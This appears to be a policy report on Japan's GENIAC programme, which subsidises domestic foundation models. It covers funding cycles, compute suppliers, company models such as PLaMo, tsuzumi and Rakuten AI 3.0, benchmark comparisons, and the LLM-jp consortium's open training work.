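# Japan's foundation model developers and the GENIAC support programme

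## Why Japan subsidises its own models, and how GENIAC works

The Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) is a Japanese government programme that pays part of the cost of developing AI models in Japan. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) started it in February 2024 with the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), the public agency that selects projects and pays out the ministry's money. GENIAC is part of a wider effort since 2023 by Japanese companies, universities and ministries to build their own large language models, so that they don't depend wholly on American and Chinese ones.

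A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numerical values that training adjusts. In pre-training, the longest stage, the developer runs up to trillions of tokens through the model and corrects the parameters a little after each batch. A developer who trains from scratch starts with random parameters. In continued pre-training, the developer takes an existing model, such as Llama from America's Meta or Qwen from China's Alibaba, and trains it further, in Japan mostly on Japanese text. This is far cheaper, but the result is still built on a foreign model. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then trains the model to follow instructions or do a particular task.

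The main cost of training a foundation model is compute, or processor time on graphics chips (GPUs). As a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Four hundred Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would take roughly 87 days.

Seven companies and one consortium appear throughout this report. NTT, the former telephone monopoly, develops models called tsuzumi. NEC, the electronics and IT services group, has cotomi. Fujitsu sells Takane, a Japanese-language model for companies with confidential data. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms group SoftBank, builds the Sarashina series. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, makes PLaMo, which it first developed through a subsidiary, Preferred Elements. ELYZA, part of the telecoms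 group KDDI, adapts open models such as Llama to Japanese. Customer Cloud, the least known of the seven, offers a model for government offices. LLM-jp, a research consortium around the National Institute of Informatics (NII), publishes its models along with the data and methods behind them.

### The ministry's case

When GENIAC's third round began in July 2025, Takuya Watanabe, director of METI's AI strategy office, said that Japan had to strengthen its own development capabilities as well as use AI (METI, *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Kicks Off, Advancing Japan's Generative AI Ecosystem*, 2025). Two months earlier, he had told developers and their potential customers that Japan must not remain merely a "user" (METI, 2026).

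One argument for the subsidies is that Japan pays far more to foreign suppliers of cloud services, software licences and online advertising than it earns from selling them abroad. The METI official 杉之尾 (2024), in *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について*, put this "digital deficit" at ¥5.4 trillion for 2023 and warned that full dependence on foreign AI would widen it. 秋元 (2025), in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, reported a deficit of ¥6.7 trillion for 2024 and a ministry projection of about ¥10 trillion in 2030, more than Japan spends on crude oil.

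Japan also subsidises its own models for economic security and to address labour shortages. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) presents AI robots as an answer to a shrinking, ageing workforce and as a way to secure "autonomy and indispensability". In Japanese economic policy, this phrase roughly means not depending on other countries for essentials while making them depend on Japan.

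These reasons do not all support the same policy. A short-staffed call centre can use an American model if it works as well as a Japanese one. Only the deficit and security arguments support making models in Japan, and they apply just as much to the computers that run those models.

### How a project gets its money

GENIAC's money comes from a research programme for the mobile networks that will follow 5G. METI pays into a fund, and NEDO makes grants from it. The link between GENIAC and telecoms is loose. METI's *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について* describes generative AI as a killer application of the post-5G era.

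NEDO publishes a call and applicants submit a plan with a budget, a schedule and measurable performance targets. METI's information policy bureau screens the proposals first, NEDO screens them again, and a NEDO committee makes the final choice. Reviewers look at novelty, the team's experience with large GPU clusters and whether the applicant has arranged its compute. Companies that promise wage rises earn extra points. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), the guidelines for cycle 3, allows foreign companies' Japanese subsidiaries to apply if they commit to developing models in Japan for the long term.

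Under the cycle 2 rules, in METI's *計算リソースについて* (2024), eligible projects include training a model from scratch, continued pre-training of an existing model from any country, and fine-tuning a model developed in Japan. Fine-tuning a foreign model does not qualify on its own. The cycle 4 rules keep the same definition of eligible work, so a model that counts as "domestic" under GENIAC can be built on an American or Chinese one.

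In GENIAC's first call, the state paid all the compute costs of small companies and start-ups, and half those of large companies. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024) described the compute as virtually free for the seven chosen organisations. Since the supplementary call in early 2024, smaller applicants have received two thirds and large companies half. Cycle 2 extended the subsidy to the cost of outside contractors who prepare training data. In cycle 4, smaller firms can also claim consumables and some travel.

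At first, METI rented the machines itself. For the first call, METI's *計算リソースについて* offered Google Cloud servers, or nodes, with eight H100 chips each. Applicants could ask for 50 nodes for six months, or for 31 or 32 nodes for the last two months, and those with more ambitious plans could request up to 100. The provisional price was ¥14 million per node per month, including a 10% margin for storage and exchange-rate movements. At that price, the largest standard slot came to ¥4.2 billion, and the 87-day training run described above would have cost about ¥2 billion.

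Microsoft's Azure cloud supplied the compute for the supplementary call, and METI's *計算リソースについて* limited each company to 60 nodes. In cycle 2, every applicant had to arrange its own supplier but could also request up to 100 nodes that METI had reserved at Amazon Web Services. Since cycle 3, recipients have arranged all their compute themselves. Most of it is priced in dollars, so METI lets them budget for a weaker yen.

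In return, the state asks for fairly little openness. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), the guidelines for cycle 4, require recipients to share know-how, for example in technical blogs or talks, as far as they can make it public. Recipients don't have to release data, code or models, and they keep the intellectual property. The cycle 3 terms also require them to report on commercial progress every year for five years, and NEDO may reclaim some or all of the grant if the project makes money.

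METI also runs a community around the grants, with seminars, an online channel for developers, and events where they meet possible customers. At the fourth of these events, in May 2025, 18 GENIAC companies showed their work to about 120 guests.

### Four cycles

| Cycle | Projects | Budget | Typical winners | Funded among the seven companies and LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: February to August 2024 | 10 | ¥8.45 billion (Google Cloud) plus ¥1 billion (Microsoft Azure) | Mostly language models: University of Tokyo, Stockmark, Sakana AI | Preferred Elements, Fujitsu, ELYZA; NII for LLM-jp |
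| 2: October 2024 to April 2025 | 20 | No separate total in METI's slides | Turing (self-driving cars), SyntheticGestalt (drug molecules), AiHUB (anime) | Preferred Elements with Preferred Networks |
| 3: August 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | Up to ¥10 billion | Direava (surgery), Airion (factory control code), Rakuten (Japanese language model) | Preferred Networks |
| 4: chosen June 2026 | 16 | About ¥10 billion | Sakana AI (agents for Japanese business practice), Mercari (second-hand goods search), newmo (robot taxis) | Preferred Networks |

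The official lists show that most of the companies behind Japan's best-known commercial models have received GENIAC compute support once or not at all. NTT, NEC, SB Intuitions and Customer Cloud appear in none of the four compute cycles. Fujitsu and ELYZA took part only in the first, whose ten recipients are listed in METI (2024). Of these seven companies, only Preferred Networks, alone or with its subsidiary, took part in all four.

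LLM-jp received direct support once, for a model with 172 billion parameters. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* includes NII in cycle 2, but as a research partner of the image company DataGrid. In cycle 3, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧* includes a medical model from the company Precision that builds on an LLM-jp model.

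The first three lists add up to 54 projects, while 秋元 counts 53. The difference is likely due to Alt, a company that is on the cycle 2 list but missing from the ministry's account of that cycle's progress meeting.

### From language models to robots

Preferred Networks' four grants show how the programme changed direction. The company used cycle 1 to prepare very large general models, and cycle 2 to build a training dataset and language models from it. Its cycle 3 project was a small model that interprets images for drones and surveillance cameras. In cycle 4, according to NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, it is working on a model of materials.

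In July 2025, Kazuyuki Takada of NEDO described the shift in similar terms, from large language models in the first cycle to models for particular industries in the second and a still wider range in the third, as quoted in METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Awardees Present Initiatives Driving Real-World AI Adoption* (2025). Budgets also encouraged this shift. The first seven recipients shared ¥8.45 billion, about ¥1.2 billion each. Cycle 3 offered at most ¥10 billion to 24 projects, or about ¥420 million each, and cycle 4 offered about ¥625 million each. GPU rental prices have changed since 2023 and grants vary in size, but an average award in either of these later cycles would not cover much of the cost of training a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch. METI has since assigned the development of a large general model to a separate project run by the company Noetra.

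Besides compute, GENIAC now funds the collection of data that model developers could use. SoftBank gathered call-centre speech under this scheme, and Preferred Networks gathered three-dimensional data on buildings. In May 2026 METI announced nine more data projects, on making factory and other company records usable for AI. It also announced two robotics projects, on models that directly control vehicles, drones or ships. The robotics grants can run for up to three years, compared with the usual six months for a compute cycle.

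SB Intuitions finally entered GENIAC through this robot strand, announcing its selection in September 2026 (*製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択*, 2026). The project concerns two-armed robots on mass-production lines. The company plans to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data. It then plans to speed the model up through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. A separate model will predict when the robot is about to fail, so that a person can step in remotely. Collecting examples of every rare mishap makes robot training data expensive, and the company hopes remote help will let it avoid this.

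### Prizes, and a safety theme that lasted one round

Since 2025 METI and NEDO have also run a contest, GENIAC-PRIZE, which rewards finished applications. The first round offered about ¥800 million in three areas. METI and NEDO's *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要* lists these as AI agents for manufacturing and customer support, tools to speed up official examination work (with patents as the test case), and ways to find and reduce the risks of generative AI.

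In the safety area, entrants had to name a specific risk, show why it mattered, and submit a working technique against it and a sound way to measure the effect. The judges included a researcher from Japan's AI Safety Institute. First prize was ¥70 million, and promising entries could win at least ¥5 million at a trial stage.

The contest's rules on Japanese models differed by category. Entrants in manufacturing and customer support had to build and test an agent on a domestic model, but they could then enter one that ran on a foreign model if they explained why they had rejected the domestic ones. The organisers promised to pass feedback to Japanese developers, which makes the contest a kind of market survey too. Examination tools earned extra points for using a domestic model, while in the safety category using one made no difference. In manufacturing, the air-conditioner maker Daikin and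 its partner Fairy Devices took first place, and NEDO's *「GENIAC-PRIZE」受賞者一覧* also records a ¥5 million award for an industrial robot system that uses PLaMo.

GENIAC-PRIZE dropped its safety theme in 2026. METI's *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (2026) lists two themes. The first offers up to ¥600 million for easing labour shortages among essential workers. The second offers ¥30 million, plus compute worth up to ¥400 million, for students who develop open models for robots and other machines.

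### What the grants have produced

METI and NEDO think well of the results. NEDO says in its rules for the 2025 contest that the first cycle produced models on a par with the best in the world, and 秋元 cites a 100-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. Ricoh and Stockmark, both recipients, say their cycle 2 models surpassed GPT-4o at reading business documents.

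These results show that Japanese teams can train large models and can beat a strong general model in areas they know well. They are weaker evidence for the larger claim, because the comparisons cover Japanese or narrow tasks and often use tests that the developers wrote themselves. GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, and a Japanese company choosing a model in late 2026 has newer ones to consider.

METI's *GENIAC to Further Support Generative AI Development in Japan* (2025), an account of the cycle 2 progress meeting, describes technical problems at two developers. Future Corporation's Japanese and program-code data were so noisy that its model's scores kept falling until the company filtered the data. ABEJA built on Alibaba's Qwen and could not stop its model from occasionally answering in Chinese, even after further training on Japanese and English. Future and Ubitus's tourism project both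 used versions of Llama. Much of what GENIAC paid for in that cycle was therefore skill in adapting foreign models. That skill is useful and fits the programme's first aim of building expertise, but it does not make Japan independent of foreign models.

There are few independent assessments of GENIAC. The closest to an official review is a study of how Japan should develop foundation models and get the most out of GENIAC, for which NEDO (2025) invited bids in December 2025. In the brief, NEDO assumes that the programme is valuable. A stricter evaluation would be possible, since applicants in cycle 4 agree to let METI and outside researchers use their data to measure the policy's effects.

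The most pointed criticism comes from guests at the May 2025 matching event, and METI, to its credit, published it. Yutaka Terasawa of the IT company ITOCHU Techno-Solutions praised the support but found relatively few models ready for immediate use. Takuya Ban of Nomura Research Institute wanted common benchmarks based on business tasks, and comparisons with leading foreign models. Takeshi Otsuka of the education company Benesse regretted that the event was closed to other firms. None of them is hostile to the programme, and Nomura Research Institute won a cycle 3 grant that summer.

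If METI has responded to these criticisms, it has done so through the later rules. In Cycle 4, applicants get extra points for testing their model with a user company during the project, and more if that company is abroad. METI also asks them to publish which problems the model solved. These changes address Terasawa's complaint but do less to address Ban's, because each applicant still proposes its own performance targets.

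### Whose computers?

According to the programme's own documents, Google and Microsoft supplied the computing for cycle 1, and Amazon was METI's bulk supplier in cycle 2. This contradicts the entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *GENIAC* (2026), which states that recipients use GPU clusters on domestic infrastructure and that early participants included the cloud company Sakura Internet and SoftBank. Some of the US companies' servers may be in Japan, but METI's notices specify the vendor and type of machine, not the location. In the later cycles, recipients may choose a Japanese cloud, but the rules don't require it.

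The OECD entry probably confuses two subsidies. Sakura Internet received up to ¥50.1 billion from METI and SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion, but under an economic security programme for building data centres, according to 杉之尾. Neither company was a recipient in GENIAC's first cycle.

Developers had a practical reason to buy compute abroad. In 2023 Japan's largest public AI computer, ABCI, offered 0.8 exaflops (0.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) to some 3,000 users, and METI estimated that the leading models had needed more than ten times that capacity. Since cycle 2, GENIAC has also barred recipients from buying compute from public research institutes, which appears to rule out ABCI. Waiting for Japanese clouds to grow would have delayed the developers by a year or more.

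Training on American cloud services only partly serves the aim of autonomy. A company that has trained a model from scratch on Amazon's machines can take the parameters and run the model in Japan, and its engineers keep what they have learned. But the company needs a supplier again for its next training run. As long as that supplier is American, the subsidy adds to Japan's digital deficit, even though reducing that deficit is one of METI's reasons for the subsidy. Relying on American suppliers also exposes developers to the exchange rate, American export policy and the priorities of cloud companies that build competing models.

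The data-centre subsidies are meant to close this gap. 秋元 reports 9.8 exaflops of subsidised capacity in Japan by March 2025 and expects 60 by March 2028. Japanese companies such as Sakura Internet and SoftBank own the machines in the new centres, but the machines use Nvidia chips. METI is also paying Preferred Networks to develop its own, more power-efficient AI processor, with the next generation due in 2026.

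## The company models: what each is built on and how well it performs

Japanese developers can depend on foreign suppliers for the model as well as the computers. Preferred Networks, NTT, NEC and SB Intuitions train their own models from scratch. Fujitsu, ELYZA and rinna (a Tokyo company that publishes Japanese versions of open models) build with or on foreign models. The table leaves out Customer Cloud, whose model is for government offices.

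| Company | Model | Parameters | Date | Starting point | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 3.0 Prime | 31 billion in the largest PLaMo 3 base model | June 2026 | From scratch | Commercial; open-weight base models with limits on business use |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2 | 30 billion | October 2025 | From scratch | Commercial |
| NEC | cotomi v3 | Undisclosed | By early 2026 | From scratch | Commercial |
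| SB Intuitions | Sarashina2 | Up to 70 billion | 2024 | From scratch | Open weights |
| Fujitsu | Takane 32B | 32 billion | By early 2026 | Developed with Cohere (Canada) | Commercial |
| ELYZA | ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | May 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Open weights |
| rinna | Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B | 32 billion | February 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Open weights |

The evidence for these starting points is uneven. Preferred Networks has published long technical reports. NTT has published less, but its executive 木下 (2025) states in *NTT版LLM tsuzumi 2 進化のポイント* that the company developed tsuzumi from scratch without relying on foreign open models. NEC does not disclose the size of cotomi, so outsiders largely have to rely on the company's own account. SB Intuitions lets anyone download Sarashina2 and says it has one of Japan's largest computing clusters.

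Fujitsu built the first Takane in 2024 on Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters. The government is trying out a 32-billion-parameter version, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, so that version must be either compressed from the larger one or built on another model. ELYZA and rinna include the name of the foreign base model in their own models' names. ELYZA's earlier models were built on Llama, and in January 2026 it released a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token (codenote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*).

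### PLaMo, from 100 billion parameters to 8 billion

Preferred Elements began training PLaMo-100B in February 2024 with funding from GENIAC's first cycle. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 1.3 trillion in English and 0.7 trillion in Japanese. Because good Japanese text was scarce, the team cleaned 20 snapshots of Common Crawl, an American archive of the web, into about 460 billion tokens. Japanese made up 30% of the first 1.5 trillion training tokens and half of the rest.

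The design closely resembles Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the parameters are new. Each H100 chip ran at about 540 trillion operations per second, or 27% of its theoretical maximum for 8-bit numbers. At that speed, pre-training takes about 617,000 GPU-hours, or 64 days on 400 chips. At METI's provisional price for cycle 1, this would cost roughly ¥1.5 billion.

That was enough for one full run, with little room to experiment. The team added two techniques to keep training stable, and it was, but Abe and colleagues can't tell whether the techniques helped without a second run of the same size. They also tried to save time by using 8-bit numbers in the final layer, which predicts the next token. Training looked almost normal, but benchmark scores were poor, so the team switched that layer to 16-bit numbers.

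After fine-tuning, PLaMo-100B beat GPT-4-0125-Preview, an OpenAI model from January 2024, on two Japanese benchmarks, Jaster and Rakuda. GENIAC's rules barred developers from training on Jaster's training data, which makes the Jaster result more credible.

PLaMo 2, from 2025, uses a hybrid design called Samba, which Preferred Networks describes in its *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025). A standard transformer compares each new token with all earlier ones, so its memory use grows with the length of the document. Samba keeps memory use constant by combining Mamba, which maintains a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, with sliding-window attention, which covers only a recent stretch of it. But the model had trouble retrieving details from long texts, and the company went back to full attention in a later stage of training, which gave up much of the memory saving.

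The company saved more on training by using the parameters of a small PLaMo model as the starting point for a larger one, which learned faster than it would have from random values. It then pruned its 31-billion-parameter model to 8 billion, keeping only the most important parameters. Pruning damages a model, so the company retrained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the larger model's predictions. For each token, it learned from the larger model's 128 most likely candidates out of a vocabulary of 100,000, because storing all 100,000 would have used too much memory.

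The pruned model, PLaMo 2.1 8B, scored 0.635 on JMMLU, a Japanese multiple-choice exam across many subjects. An 8-billion-parameter PLaMo 2 trained without pruning scored 0.572. PLaMo-100B, which GENIAC had funded a year earlier and which has about twelve times as many parameters, scored 0.575. But the unpruned 8B model was better than the pruned one at writing both Japanese and code.

NEDO's results sheet for PLaMo 2 reports the same gain on JMMLU. On JHumanEval, a set of coding tasks in Japanese, the sheet gives the 8B model a score of 0.70, against 0.60 for a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters. But a note shows that PLaMo used a debugger, and the company's own technical report gives its two 8B models lower scores of 0.46 and 0.37.

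PLaMo 2 also shows how hard it is to build a domestic model without relying on foreign ones, even when training from scratch. The company used its own PLaMo-100B to translate English texts into Japanese and to paraphrase Japanese Wikipedia, but it generated its synthetic mathematics problems mainly with Microsoft's Phi-3.5.

Preferred Networks developed PLaMo 3 with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute that has collected Japanese web pages for years. NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* reports that the collection contains 22.9 terabytes of text from about 38 billion pages. They produced base models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters. NICT lists these among the results of a project on ABCI 3.0, the current version of Japan's public AI supercomputer, so PLaMo 3 also had public support outside GENIAC. In the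 same project, NICT trained its own 208-billion-parameter model from scratch, partly on synthetic data from Preferred Networks.

Preferred Networks turned the shared base models into a commercial product, PLaMo 3.0 Prime. It released a trial version in March 2026 and the full version on 22 June, with a mode that reasons in writing before answering (Morishige, 2026, *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*). Anyone who accepts the licence can download the largest base model, but commercial users have to contact the company first, according to Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*.

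### Models for a customer's own server

Most models in the table have about 30 billion parameters, while the largest open models from abroad have a trillion or more. Cost is one reason. Another is that the companies want to sell to customers who won't send confidential documents to an outside cloud. One such customer is Pronexus, which helps listed companies prepare financial disclosures. In April 2026 it began translating earnings reports and notices of shareholder meetings with PLaMo running on its own servers, according to Pronexus and Preferred Networks' *プロネクサスとPFN、国産生成AI基盤モデルPLaMoによる開示・IR分野の業務プロセス高度化・効率化に向け連携を開始* (2026).

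NTT has published hardware cost estimates for such customers. If each parameter takes up one byte, a 30-billion-parameter model such as tsuzumi 2 needs 30 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single older Nvidia A100 chip, which NTT prices at ¥5 million. Kinoshita assumes that a 400-billion-parameter model the size of Meta's Llama 4 needs eight H100 chips, at about ¥50 million, and that DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with about 700 billion parameters, needs sixteen, at about ¥100 million. He concludes that tsuzumi 2 cuts hardware costs to between a twentieth and a tenth of those for the larger models.

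His totals don't match his own price of ¥10 million per H100, which would give ¥80 million and ¥160 million and make tsuzumi look even cheaper. However, he leaves out running costs, and he compares the price of each machine rather than the cost per answer, even though a larger machine can serve more people at once. More importantly, the saving comes from the model's size, not from where it was made. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fits on the same A100.

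A small model is also cheaper to train for a particular industry. NTT tested tsuzumi 2 on a Japanese financial planning exam, where it scored 0.54 without extra examples, 0.70 with 200 and 0.77 with 1,900. Google's Gemma 2 27B reached only 0.64 with 1,900. This is good evidence that a bank could adapt tsuzumi with little data. It is weaker evidence that a bank should prefer tsuzumi, because NTT had also given its model extra financial knowledge and compared it with an outdated version of Gemma, although it uses the newer Gemma 3 elsewhere in the same slides.

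Preferred Networks has released an even smaller model. Its translation model came out in November 2026 in four sizes, starting at 0.8 billion parameters, and the company demonstrated the smallest running on a phone in flight mode. Companies with annual revenue of up to ¥1 billion can use the models for free, according to PLaMo翻訳's *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026).

### How well they perform

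The Swallow team, which works with the Institute of Science Tokyo and the public research institute AIST, runs a leaderboard that tests models in Japanese under the same conditions. The leaderboard is independent of the companies in the table, though the team also makes its own models. In August 2025, Swallow LLM reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had the highest average on five Japanese tasks, at 0.891. The best open model was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 0.823. The team does not discuss any of the models in the table in its commentary, so the fullest comparisons come from the companies.

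Two of the Swallow team's findings are still useful for judging the company models. Leading models solved mathematics and science problems about equally well in Japanese and English, so special training in Japanese is unlikely to improve those skills much. It is more likely to help with knowledge about Japan. On a quiz that tests this knowledge, the team's own 70-billion-parameter adaptation of Llama scored 0.658, compared with 0.635 for OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-120b.

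Preferred Networks found a similar split when it compared base models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Starting point | Knowledge (JMMLU) | Code (JHumanEval) | Japanese writing (pfgen-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 2.1 8B | From scratch | 0.635 | 0.372 | 0.725 |
| Sarashina2 7B | From scratch | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3 8B | Foreign original | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.560 |
| PLaMo 2 31B | From scratch | 0.672 | 0.488 | 0.817 |
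| Qwen2.5 32B | Foreign original | 0.786 | 0.628 | 0.587 |
| ABEJA Qwen2.5 32B | Japanese adaptation | 0.802 | 0.463 | 0.774 |

PLaMo writes much better Japanese than the Qwen models of similar size, and it also beat Qwen3 8B on questions specific to Japan, such as Japanese idioms, history and geography. Qwen is well ahead in general knowledge and code, even when the questions are in Japanese. Preferred Networks created pfgen-bench, the test on which PLaMo does best, but it also published results from the tests PLaMo lost.

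More than a year later, the gap in general knowledge had not closed everywhere. In November 2026, Preferred Networks released a finance version of PLaMo 3 8B. According to FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026), extra training raised the model's average on a test of Japanese financial knowledge from 48.0 to 55.8. It scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (43.0) but lower than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B (60.1) and French company Mistral's Ministral 3 14B (62.8), neither of which is a finance model. However, it beat Qwen3.5-9B by 14 points on the questions about Japanese securities rules and practice.

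Preferred Networks used its own MN-Core 2 chips for the stage of this training in which the model learns from example answers. It used Nvidia H100s for the rest, including the most computationally demanding part.

NTT makes broader claims for tsuzumi 2. In October 2025 it reported Japanese-language scores among the best in the world for the model's size, and comparable to those of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, both released in August 2025. NTT chose the tests. One used questions to its own finance help desk, a realistic task that nobody outside NTT can repeat.

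Preferred Networks made the boldest claim in October 2026, when it announced that its translation model, PLaMo 3 Translate 31B, had beaten OpenAI's 2026 models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in average score across four benchmarks. *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型* (杨, 2026) reports a price of ¥14 per 100,000 characters of input. If independent tests confirm the result, a Japanese company will have matched the leading models in one commercially useful task.

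The companies are further behind on general tasks. The newest rival in their general comparisons is GPT-5.1, from November 2025. PLaMo 2.2 Prime equalled it on JFBench, a Japanese benchmark, according to codenote. Even by the companies' own figures, the best Japanese models are therefore about a year behind the frontier of late 2026. The gap is probably wider in knowledge and code, where PLaMo 2 31B, from 2025, trailed a Qwen model of the same size from September 2024.

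### What counts as domestic?

NTT defines a domestic model by what it is built on, and 木下 contrasts the company's tsuzumi with the Llama-based models of ELYZA and Ricoh. The government's definition of a domestic model is looser. *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), on the Digital Agency's choice of models for its own staff, stresses models that Japanese companies develop and that suit the country's language, culture and values. An adapted Llama or Qwen can meet that description, and GENIAC's rules also allow one.

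The argument for training a model from scratch is that it gives a company more control. A company that adapts Qwen can keep using the copy it has downloaded, whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government later decides. But it doesn't know exactly what text the model was trained on, and it can't remove harmful material from that text and train the model again. It also has no say over the next version. If Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, companies that only adapt them would have to keep using an ageing base model or learn to pre-train their own.

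Developers that adapt existing models argue that the results are better and cheaper. The scores of ABEJA's version of Qwen2.5 support the claim of better results. Extra Japanese training closed most of its gap with PLaMo 2 31B in Japanese writing, and it kept its large lead over PLaMo in knowledge. However, adapting a model can damage its existing abilities. The ABEJA model's coding score fell from 0.628 to 0.463, slightly below PLaMo's. ABEJA also never fully stopped its GENIAC model from slipping into Chinese.

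Adapting an existing model makes more sense for most business uses today, because a customer who wants contracts summarised gains little from knowing who trained the original. Control matters more in defence, intelligence and other work where the state must be able to inspect and replace the whole system. Building "from scratch" is still a matter of degree. PLaMo, for example, relied on Nvidia chips, an American web archive and some American synthetic data. Its developers can replace each of these, but a company that adapts Qwen would have to start again to replace it.

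### Rakuten AI 3.0 and the question of disclosure

In March 2026 the internet group Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC had paid part of the training cost. The model has about 700 billion parameters and uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of them are used for each token. Rakuten (2026) stated that it had drawn on "the best from the open source community" and added its own bilingual data and engineering, but it didn't name a base model.

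Users soon found the label "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file of RakutenAI-3.0, the news site Coinlive reported, and the model was the same size as DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. The Hugging Face model card for a compressed version, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, also lists 671 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3's architecture. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone modify and republish its work, provided they keep the licence text. According to the technology blog KOCPC, Rakuten first published the model without that text and added a notice of DeepSeek's copyright after public criticism.

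Rakuten probably continued training DeepSeek's model. It did not claim in its announcement to have trained from scratch, and a copyright notice would make little sense if it had borrowed only the design. The matching architecture doesn't prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's trained parameters, since anyone can train a new model using a published design. Coinlive and KOCPC are also minor outlets.

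GENIAC's rules allow this, so the problem is disclosure. Readers of the announcement would have learned that the state helped pay for Japan's largest model, but not that a Chinese company had probably done most of the pre-training. METI could prevent a repeat by requiring recipients to name their base model when they publish.

### Sakana AI changes course

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up with grants from GENIAC's first and fourth cycles, used to argue for adapting and combining existing models. In a funding announcement, it called training yet another large model from scratch "reinventing the wheel". Its product Namazu adapts open models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese, and Fugu coordinates several outside models on one task (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*).

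On 26 October 2026 Sakana AI announced that it would pre-train its own family of language models, provisionally named Sawara. David Ha, its chief executive, now says Japan's AI sovereignty depends on three abilities: pre-training, further training to fit Japanese values, and combining foreign frontier models with domestic ones. Sakana already sold products for the last two. Training Sawara from scratch will also give the company control over the data and methods, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026).

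Ha still has his old doubts. In his opening speech at the event, published by Sakana AI (2026), he called foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history, and PLaMo-100B supports this claim. Sakana therefore plans to start with a small model, Sawara Small. It plans to begin pre-training in December 2026 and publish the weights in spring 2027, so that customers can run the model on their own machines. A larger model is to follow.

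## LLM-jp: a fully open Japanese model

LLM-jp, the consortium around the National Institute of Informatics (NII), publishes its model weights, as Sakana AI plans to do, but also releases most of its training data, its code and its failed runs. This lets outsiders check how it built a model and try to reproduce it.

LLM-jp began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 researchers in language processing. Its founding paper, *LLM-jp* (2024), gives several reasons for training Japanese models. Japanese made up only 0.11% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, models trained mainly in English might overshadow Japanese culture, and Japan's intellectual assets might flow abroad if the country relied entirely on foreign models. Training a large model takes more people and computers than one laboratory has, so the group shared everything, including its discussions and mistakes. By June 2024 it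 had more than 1,500 participants from universities and companies.

At first, nobody on the model-building team had solid experience training a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten servers. A network fault forced the team to train its first model on 96 graphics chips instead of 128. That model, with 13 billion parameters, came out in October 2023, and an improved version followed in April 2024.

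### What the 172-billion-parameter model showed

LLM-jp then tried to train a model the size of GPT-3, and its first attempts failed. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* describes two versions, trained on 0.7 and 1.4 trillion tokens, that performed far worse than expected because of epsilon, a setting in AdamW, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. AdamW divides each adjustment by a measure of how strong recent training signals were. Epsilon is a small constant added to this divisor to prevent division by zero, but too large a value shrinks the adjustments and slows learning. NII published both failed models for other researchers to study, and NEDO counts the discovery of epsilon's importance among the results of its GENIAC grant.

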